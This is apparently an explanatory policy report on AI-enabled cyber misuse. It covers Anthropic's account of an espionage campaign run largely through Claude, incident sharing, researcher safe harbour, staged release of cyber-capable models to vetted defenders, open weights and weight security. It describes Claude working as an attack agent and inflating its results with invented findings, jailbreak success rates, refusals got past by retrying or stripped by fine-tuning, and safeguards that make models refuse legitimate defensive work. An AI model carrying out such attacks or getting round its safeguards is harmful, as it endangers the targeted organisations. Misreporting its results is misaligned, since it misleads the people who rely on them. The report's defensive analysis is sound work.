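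Anthropic investigated for ten days. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. The company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate operations spread across many targets or accounts.

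Claude's errors also caused problems for the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. No one should count on these errors as a safeguard, because developers are trying to make models more accurate for everybody.

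### What outside experts doubted

The most common complaint was about missing evidence. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Without them, an organisation couldn't find out whether the same group had attacked it. The Stack quoted a security consultant who made the same criticism and described Anthropic's report as 10% valuable and 90% showing off.

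Others doubted how autonomous the attack had been. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Murray likewise thought it odd that the attackers would get more reliable work from Claude Code than ordinary users do, and suggested that the model's errors might explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded.

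Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" (rules that favour established companies) were manipulating him. Anthropic gains attention from such announcements, and LeCun worked for a competitor, but neither fact establishes what happened.

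Tentler's objection is weaker than the one about missing evidence. Anthropic never claimed Claude was reliable for the attackers. An automated system can tolerate many failures if it keeps trying and someone checks the results, and a spy agency may be satisfied with a few successes out of 30. The missing indicators are harder to excuse because the attackers must still have used particular servers and accounts, although standard tools leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware.

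Anthropic also seriously misstated the attack's speed. A day after publishing its web summary, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correct rate is still much faster than a person could manage. But only Anthropic had the full records of what Claude did, so outsiders could not find such an error themselves. The campaign's existence and its use of Claude are credible, but the 80–90% figure and the attribution to China rest mainly on Anthropic's word.

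### Sharing what monitoring finds

The institute asks developers to prepare for cases like this by deciding who is responsible for responding, planning for new kinds of misuse, and considering running drills. If a hosted model proves dangerous enough, developers can go back to an earlier version or withdraw it. The institute also asks them to test their detection systems periodically, including with red teams.

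The institute then wants developers to report verified incidents to incident databases and other developers. They would first define which events to report, then use a common format so that others can compare cases. Sharing matters because each developer has records only of its own service, and an attacker whom one company bans can open an account with another. Publishing too much about detection could help attackers avoid it, so the institute suggests sharing the most sensitive details with smaller, trusted groups.

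Anthropic gave outsiders more usable detail in September 2026, when it described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It named malware the attackers used and included sections for indicators of compromise. It said every kind of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals, now used the approach it had seen in GTG-1002. It found no cyber misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credited extra safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That may be right, but the company can report only the misuse it detected.

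One of the cases has some outside support. Anthropic described a group, consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state operation, that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to infect their devices. Microsoft had published its own account of this method in July 2026, so readers could compare the two companies' descriptions, which they couldn't do for GTG-1002.

The same Russian case also suggests that indicators are losing some of their value. The group had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, change and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. A published description of one version could therefore go out of date almost immediately. Developers would do better to also share how an attacker behaves, such as how its agents pass work between stages, because behaviour is harder to change than a file.

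### Safe harbour and bounties for researchers

Outside researchers find flaws in safeguards that a developer's own staff miss. But a researcher who tries hundreds of ways to get round a refusal looks just like an attacker to a monitoring system. She may lose her account or face legal action for breaking the terms of service, so she may decide not to look for flaws, or not to tell the company about those she finds.

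The institute therefore recommends that developers publish two policies. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how to report a flaw, how the company will respond, and how researchers should make the flaw public. A safe harbour policy promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy. Developers can also give vetted researchers access to versions with fewer safeguards. Employees and the public also need a way to report problems, and the institute recommends protecting and rewarding those who do.

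An attacker can claim to be a researcher, as GTG-1002's operators claimed to be testing defences. Under a disclosure policy, the company can check whether the person reported the flaw, but its monitoring system has to either suspend the account or leave it active before any report arrives. Registering researchers in advance would make them easier to recognise, but it would exclude people who find a flaw by accident.

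The institute also recommends bounties, payments to people who report flaws, and refers developers to the programmes that software companies already run. But jailbreaks can be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, which a programmer can often remove by correcting a faulty line of code. Blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones open or make the model refuse more legitimate requests, so a bounty programme needs staff who can test for both effects after each fix.

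Receiving a bounty doesn't prove that someone is a defender, either. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

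## Should defenders get access to the most capable models first?

A developer that can't tell attackers from defenders by their requests can still choose who uses a model first. In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a staged release for models with strong cyber abilities. The developer of a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities could first offer it to verified organisations and software developers. These early users would find and fix some flaws before attackers could use the model to look for them.

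The institute warns that this depends on how quickly the rest of the cybersecurity world adapts. Organisations take time to adopt new defensive tools, and many are slow to install patches. Many old systems can no longer receive security updates. If a hospital runs one of these systems, a better model may only find flaws that staff can't repair, although they could still disconnect the system or restrict access to it.

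### From discovery to installation

The head start lasts from the day defenders first use the model until attackers have one that is equally good. In that time, somebody has to confirm that a flaw is real and report it, the software's maintainers have to write a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. If these steps take V, P and I days, and the head start lasts H days, an organisation is protected in time only if:

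V + P + I ≤ H

The numbers below are invented, for a flaw that defenders find on the first day of a 90-day head start:

| | Browser that updates itself | Hospital server updated by hand | Machine that no longer gets updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm and report the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Write the patch | 14 days | 14 days | Never |
| Install the patch | 5 days | 90 days | Never |
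| Protected | Day 26 | Day 111 | Never |

The browser's users are safe with two months to spare, while the hospital is three weeks late.

The hospital may also be in danger long before day 90. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. Here the patch comes out on day 21, so attackers without the new model might be able to exploit the flaw from about day 26. A longer head start would not close this gap, because the hospital would still take 90 days to install the patch.

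The usual rules for publishing flaws allow for some of this delay. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the software industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. In the example, the details would be published on day 66, still well before the hospital was ready.

The time needed to confirm and patch flaws matters most for software that updates itself, while for nearly all other software what matters most is how long users take to install the patch. A developer can speed up confirmation and patching by paying for help, but has little influence over installation.

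### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a staged release with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing and kept it from the public, because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the initial partners were twelve major technology companies. By 22 May the programme had about 50 partners, which Anthropic describes as organisations that build and maintain software essential to the internet and other infrastructure.

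In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

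Mozilla could fix its own browser. Progress was much slower when Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
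| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for reports directly.)

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the figure was low partly because most of the 90-day disclosure period still lay ahead and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

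Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably isn't representative. It can include only flaws already patched, and the quick ones get patched first. If the other 455 take months, the average will rise as maintainers finish them.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects by the same date, and 97 of the flaws, or about 6%, had confirmed patches. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 22 patches for 1,066 lesser ones, or about 2%, so maintainers seem to have given priority to the serious ones.

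In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Project Glasswing a fantastic public relations move and pointed out that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

His point about patching was correct when he made it, although Anthropic's count came only weeks after the launch. His claim about other models is harder to accept, since he gives no evidence for it in the post. UK AISI found that April that Mythos Preview did better than the other models it had tested, but those tests involved attacking simulated networks, which is a different skill from finding flaws in source code. Mozilla's tenfold increase is more relevant, though it comes from comparing only two models,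 both Anthropic's, and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Withholding details of unpatched flaws is hard to avoid, because attackers could use them if they were published. At the launch, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on many of these flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can realistically recover the document from it. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and check that the company already had the report in April. Until then, outsiders must rely on the six independent security firms that did most of the checking, and on Anthropic's account of what they found.

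Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a company's code for vulnerabilities. Its customers patched over 2,100 of them in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is available to the public. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. Defenders may therefore gain more from staff who can fix what a model finds than from getting the strongest model a few months early.

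Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting patches installed. This shift seems the right response to its May figures.

### How OpenAI vets defenders

OpenAI has admitted far more people but offers them different levels of access. In April 2026, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding its vetting programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In an action plan, OpenAI said it would base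 access levels on trust, "mission need" and defensive impact, and vet users more strictly for more powerful or permissive models.

By August, OpenAI offered vetted access in two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the first tier, Daybreak Blue, as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but not the model's own training to refuse. Daybreak Red is for people who develop exploits or attack systems with permission, and gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

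OpenAI tested how often each version answered advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or chain several exploits together:

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, previous model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue is hardly better than ordinary access, so a defender who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it probably needs Red. Blue may still be useful for the tasks OpenAI intends it for, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, which the test doesn't cover.

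Applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak programme have to identify themselves and describe their professional use of the models. On its *Request Daybreak Access* form, OpenAI also asks organisations whether they belong to or work for a government. It then relies on monitoring, restrictions on use, and legal attestations, which are formal statements about what the user will do. Since September 2026 it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account harder to steal. The programme's terms still prohibit vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without permission.

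OpenAI says on the form that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse. An identity check shows who someone is, which is weak evidence of what they will do. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bounties from companies he also extorted might have passed such a check. State hackers could apply through a real company.

The danger also grows with the number of users. Suppose each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being stolen or of being abused by its owner. With 50 accounts, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 0.5%. With 5,000, it is about 39% (1 − 0.9999^5,000). A developer can keep a model away from attackers more reliably by admitting fewer people, but fewer defenders can then use it.

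### What the public version of Astra refuses

OpenAI combined vetted access with a public release for GPT-6 Astra, the model it designated Critical in September 2026. The company had tested Astra with fewer restrictions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one test of turning known flaws into exploits, in which the model also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

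The public has no official access to these abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocks exploit creation. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work first, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI declined to name the organisations given early access and said it would expand access once it was confident that the model could help defenders while limiting misuse.

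OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards might catch someone who kept trying. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

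OpenAI admitted that at launch these safeguards would hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted. They might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. The public release of Astra was of limited use to these defenders until they obtained vetted access.

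### Who waits, and who decides

Staged release gives selected companies an advantage over their competitors. A software company that can search its code with the best model will have a safer product to sell, and a security company can build the model into its services. OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that the public benefits too. When Mozilla uses Mythos Preview to fix a flaw in Firefox, it protects everyone who installs the update. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software. It's a weaker reason to give a bank early access to check its own systems, since the bank's customers benefit but other banks don't.

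Small organisations have a stronger complaint. A water utility may have old equipment and few security staff, yet it will rarely be among the first to receive a new model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support over about six months. OpenAI said it would prioritise water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and similar groups. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak.

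The training and support may help more than the access, because a utility with no one to install patches gains little from a longer list of flaws. OpenAI also brings its models to smaller organisations through more than 35 products and services from its security partners. These organisations wait less, but they become customers of the companies that got access first, so the complaint about competition still applies.

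Countries outside the United States may also have to wait for access. OpenAI's $1 billion programme started in the United States, and the company said it would extend the programme to partner countries in the following weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that it has also given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Some have already used the models to get flaws fixed. The Polish team CERT Polska found six in MikroTik's router software and confirmed that the company's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. But all the recipients named are allies or partners of the United States. A hospital in a country without such ties runs much of the same software, and would have to wait for patches without being able to check its own systems with these models.

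The hardest objection to answer is that private companies decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI says it uses objective criteria, including strong identity checks, to avoid picking favourites. Yet assessing "defensive impact" and "mission need" still requires judgement. The approved organisations include defence and law enforcement bodies, some of which may also have reasons to break into systems. Outsiders can't judge whether a company chose well if it won't name its early users.

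The company can also change its terms without giving independent researchers a say, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI told members it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts starting on 29 November, even if members had opted out of training. Such sessions can contain details of unpatched flaws in other companies' products. After complaints, OpenAI promised members a way to opt out. It also ended individuals' access to Blue through its API, the interface that lets their own software use the model, from 20 November. Individuals could still use Blue through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but had to move to a business account to keep API access.

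Governments have said less about who should have access than about testing. In its draft, NIST suggests only that the first users should be "verified", without saying who should verify them or how. Under the voluntary process since created by Executive Order 14409, the US government can receive a model first and help choose the infrastructure defenders who get it next, but the developer makes the final choice. Government involvement would make the selection more accountable only if the government published its criteria, and could make foreign defenders' access depend on diplomacy.

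### How soon rivals catch up

A developer cannot control when its competitors release their models. In May 2026, Anthropic correctly predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones within a month, and other closed models had completed the range by July. On this one test, the head start lasted roughly one to three months.

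After a model's public release, safeguards still keep attackers from using everything it can do, at least until someone finds a jailbreak. Defenders' head start will end more completely once open-weight models catch up. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report in which some researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

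Early access is less valuable when defenders get only a short head start on attackers, but delaying it also does more harm. If attackers will have a similar model in three months, keeping it from defenders until then wastes their only chance to prepare. It therefore makes sense for a developer to admit useful defenders quickly and help them with patching. Developers have less to gain from a long private period in which a few partners find more flaws than anyone can fix.

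### Attack or defence?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects most cyber capabilities to help both attackers and defenders. It says whether defensive uses can counteract offensive ones will depend on the capability and the wider state of cybersecurity, and researchers have not yet worked out how.

Finding flaws in software is the ability most likely to favour defenders in the long run. The maker of a program has its source code and can check new versions before anyone installs them. A fix is permanent, and one patch can protect millions of users. Attackers have to find a new flaw each time somebody fixes an old one. Models also now produce fairly few false alarms. OpenAI reports that when ENISA and the EU's response team CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects in November 2026, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible issues they assessed.

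Attackers have an advantage because one missed flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, defenders fix 90% of them, and an attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. If the two searches are independent, the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). If defenders fix 99%, this falls to about 10%. Defenders do much better if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws, because they then fix the ones an attacker would be most likely to find.

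Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview in the spring, yet OpenAI said in November that its new model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found at least 81 "novel" ones in the browser. Some may have been in code that Mozilla had added since the spring. But if many were older, even a very thorough search leaves flaws that the next model can find, and defenders will have to repeat the work each time models improve.

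Defenders may be able to afford large AI searches for software flaws. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a search that produced patches for 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. That is about $1,270 each, which is cheap for software so widely used, but also for a criminal group that needs only a few flaws. The report says the owners have patched all of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI described in its preview of the model. If so, maintainers can keep up when a wealthy company supplies tested fixes along with its reports. In Anthropic's results in May, reports arrived faster than help.

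Early access helps much less against attacks that don't exploit a flaw in software. No patch can stop a persuasive phishing email or an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, and the NCSC's recent incidents often began in these ways. Defenders can use models to watch for such attacks, but they have to do so continuously, and a few months of early access won't remove the weakness. A developer worried mainly about phishing or movement through a network therefore has much less reason to expect a staged release to help than one whose model finds zero-days.

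Over the next few years, attackers may gain more than defenders even from models that find software flaws. Finding and exploiting flaws is getting faster, but hospitals and utilities still install patches only as fast as their staff and suppliers allow. In the longer run, the balance should shift toward defenders for software that its makers check before release and update automatically. It may not shift for old machines that can no longer receive patches. Their owners will have to replace or isolate them whichever side gets the best model first.

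## What can be done when model weights are published or stolen?

Vetting users, watching accounts and screening requests all depend on the model running on computers that its developer controls. A request to a hosted model passes through the developer's software, which can block it, record which account sent it and shut that account down. Someone who obtains published or stolen weights can run the model on a rented machine, where the developer can do none of this.

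| Safeguard | Developer hosts the model | Others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Screen every request | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring and bans | Cover every customer | Impossible on private machines |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends access for everyone | Leaves existing copies in use |
| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Users can remove it by further training |
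| Filtering the training data | Keeps some knowledge out of the model | Works until someone trains the knowledge back in |

Attackers may not need to retrain a model to get around its refusals. When UK AISI tested open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program functions). The testers got past these refusals by trying again.

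### Building protection into the weights

A developer that plans to publish weights has to put its safeguards into the model itself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests filtering dangerous material out of the training data and using training methods that make the safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best protections added after the main training did. The filtered models remained resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

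That is still a cheap attack. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 300 million tokens would take:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish the training in about nine hours. The same training for a model a hundred times larger would take nearly 900 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,600 at $3 an hour. A criminal group could afford that, although it would also need suitable training text.

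The experiment also concerned knowledge useful for biological weapons, not hacking. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out without making the model worse at writing secure code. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt, and a hacking agent with internet access can look up much of what it needs. Filtering is therefore likely to help less against cyber misuse than biological misuse.

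### Trial periods, hosting sites and public monitoring

The institute suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API before publishing its weights, so that they can see how people use it. They can still correct a mistake at that stage. But skilled attackers have good reason to avoid a service that records their requests, especially if they expect to download the model soon. A trial without much misuse is therefore weak evidence that publication will be safe. The trial may be more useful for learning about the model's abilities, since ordinary users will try things that the developer's testers did not.

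After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still work with the websites that host models for download. The institute wants these sites to adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and to look for violations. It also wants developers to help the sites deal with versions made for misuse, such as a copy stripped of its refusals and advertised to criminals. Removing that copy would hinder a novice who needs a ready-made tool, but it would hardly affect a state group that can strip out the refusals itself, or anyone who already has the file.

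The developer has no customer records for people who run the model privately. The institute suggests that the developer instead watch forums, news reports and security advisories, and plan how it will change future models and releases in response to evidence of misuse. This monitoring depends on somebody recognising which model an attacker used, and a phishing email usually contains no sign of that.

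### Guarding weights against thieves and insiders

Someone who steals a private model's weights can undo all the developer's other controls at once. The institute cites *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which explains why the weights are such a valuable target. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, reportedly costing $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief gets the trained model without paying for any of this and needs little more than computers to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

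Under its third objective, the institute asks developers to consider who would want the weights and how skilled those people are. The people likely to misuse a cyber model are already hackers. In Appendix E, the institute therefore wants developers to check that their security could stop the attackers in their threat profiles, which may include states. Developers can compare their defences with established standards and hire testers to try to break in.

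Insiders may act alone or help an outsider. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and somebody passed them on.

The institute suggests letting fewer employees access the weights and requiring two people to act together. For the most dangerous models, developers could also log how employees use them. RAND recommends starting with similar steps, including insider-threat programmes and exercises in which outside testers imitate real attackers.

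Because model weights can run to terabytes, developers can also slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff far longer to notice. Such a limit is practical because text answers to customers need little bandwidth.

The institute says that if a model's safety depends on secrecy, the developer should build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. This applies during training as well as at release, because a thief can steal an unfinished model.

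### Security levels, and what developers claim

For a report on securing model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. According to *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can defend itself only against amateurs, while level 3 addresses cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions.

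The levels give developers and governments a shared way to say which attackers a defence should stop. They measure actual protection less precisely, because RAND based them largely on expert judgement and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code commit to securing their models. They must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and put measures in place to stop them. The commitment ends for a model once its weights are public. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

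Developers have publicly set security goals below level 5. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company from the threats it aimed to stop. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended protection roughly equal to RAND's level 2 for models that reach its cyber threshold. Neither goal meets the standard in Appendix E if the threat profile includes a state. Both are the companies' own statements of intent, which outsiders can't easily check.

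Stronger protection would restrict how developers use their models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND says proven technology is enough to build these facilities now. But they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company serving millions of customers would find these limits hard to accept.

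A rival can also gain much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged industrial-scale distillation attempts against Claude and introduced new countermeasures in October, including one that stops users from modifying their conversation history.

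Attackers can also get around weight security by learning the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain them. An employee could reveal some of these methods in a brief conversation, which limits on outgoing network traffic would not prevent.

### How far open models trail on hacking

Theft also matters less if people can already download an equally capable model. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 how far two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were behind closed ones. It looked for the closed models with the most similar results on its cyber tests and counted the months between release dates:

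| | 70 short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

UK AISI concluded that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on that test must therefore have been more than seven months.

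For the short tasks, each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. When UK AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, it matched the open models to the same closed ones. The lower token limit therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

UK AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. A skilled attacker might be able to complete the difficult step and let the model continue. The gap on fully automated attacks would then overstate the practical difference between the models.

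The closed models in this comparison all came out before the large improvement that UK AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, did worse than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and was much further behind on turning browser flaws into exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

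Open models lag behind closed models in cyber capability by about as much as they do in other fields. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, put the overall gap at four to eight months.

### How long access limits help

A refusal from a hosted model stops an attacker only until he can download an equally good one. In the earlier patching example, the hospital was protected 111 days after defenders found a flaw. If an equally good model became downloadable after four months, or about 120 days, defenders would have to find the flaw within the first nine days to protect the hospital in time. If it took seven months, they would have about 14 weeks to find it.

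Closed models also keep improving, so access limits continue to protect the newest abilities. Suppose the best closed model can handle attacks that take an expert 14 hours, and time horizons double every 4.7 months for open and closed models alike. An open model that is L months behind would then have a horizon of:

14 / 2^(L / 4.7) hours

This gives about 7.8 hours for a four-month lag and 5 hours for a seven-month lag. Access limits would keep the ability to carry out longer attacks from most attackers for a few months, until they could download a model capable of them. That delay is useful if defenders use it to fix systems.

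### The case for publishing weights, and the case against

Open weights have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data or details of its security weaknesses to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its systems, and no supplier can change the terms or withdraw the model during an investigation. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, which hosted services rarely allow. UK AISI recognises most of these benefits and uses open weights in some of its safety research.

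Open models may also refuse fewer legitimate requests. In the study of an authorised cyber defence competition, the open-source model refused the smallest share of them. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, says they can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Hugging Face has an interest in saying so, but the refusal rates make the claim plausible.

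The economic argument for open models is about price and competition. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported in December that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had told lawmakers that open models lower AI costs across many industries. Lower prices also help small organisations that can't afford the best closed models, but criminals benefit from them too.

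The main argument against publishing model weights is that nobody can reverse it, whereas a developer that waits too long can still publish later. UK AISI therefore describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as creating a persistent and irreversible risk.

Much of this disagreement depends on which model is being released. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk and still benefits defenders. The case for delay is much stronger for the first open model that can break into a hardened network by itself, because its release would make that ability permanently available to every criminal group. A developer could first offer such a model to defenders through an API and publish the weights after defenders have had time to prepare, though a competitor may publish sooner.

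### US policy on open weights

In July 2024, after a study under Executive Order 14110, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It recommended that officials keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

That September, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, sent NIST comments on its first draft. The group says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the January 2025 version. There, NIST suggests caution before publishing weights and measures to take afterwards, but doesn't advise developers in general to keep their weights private.

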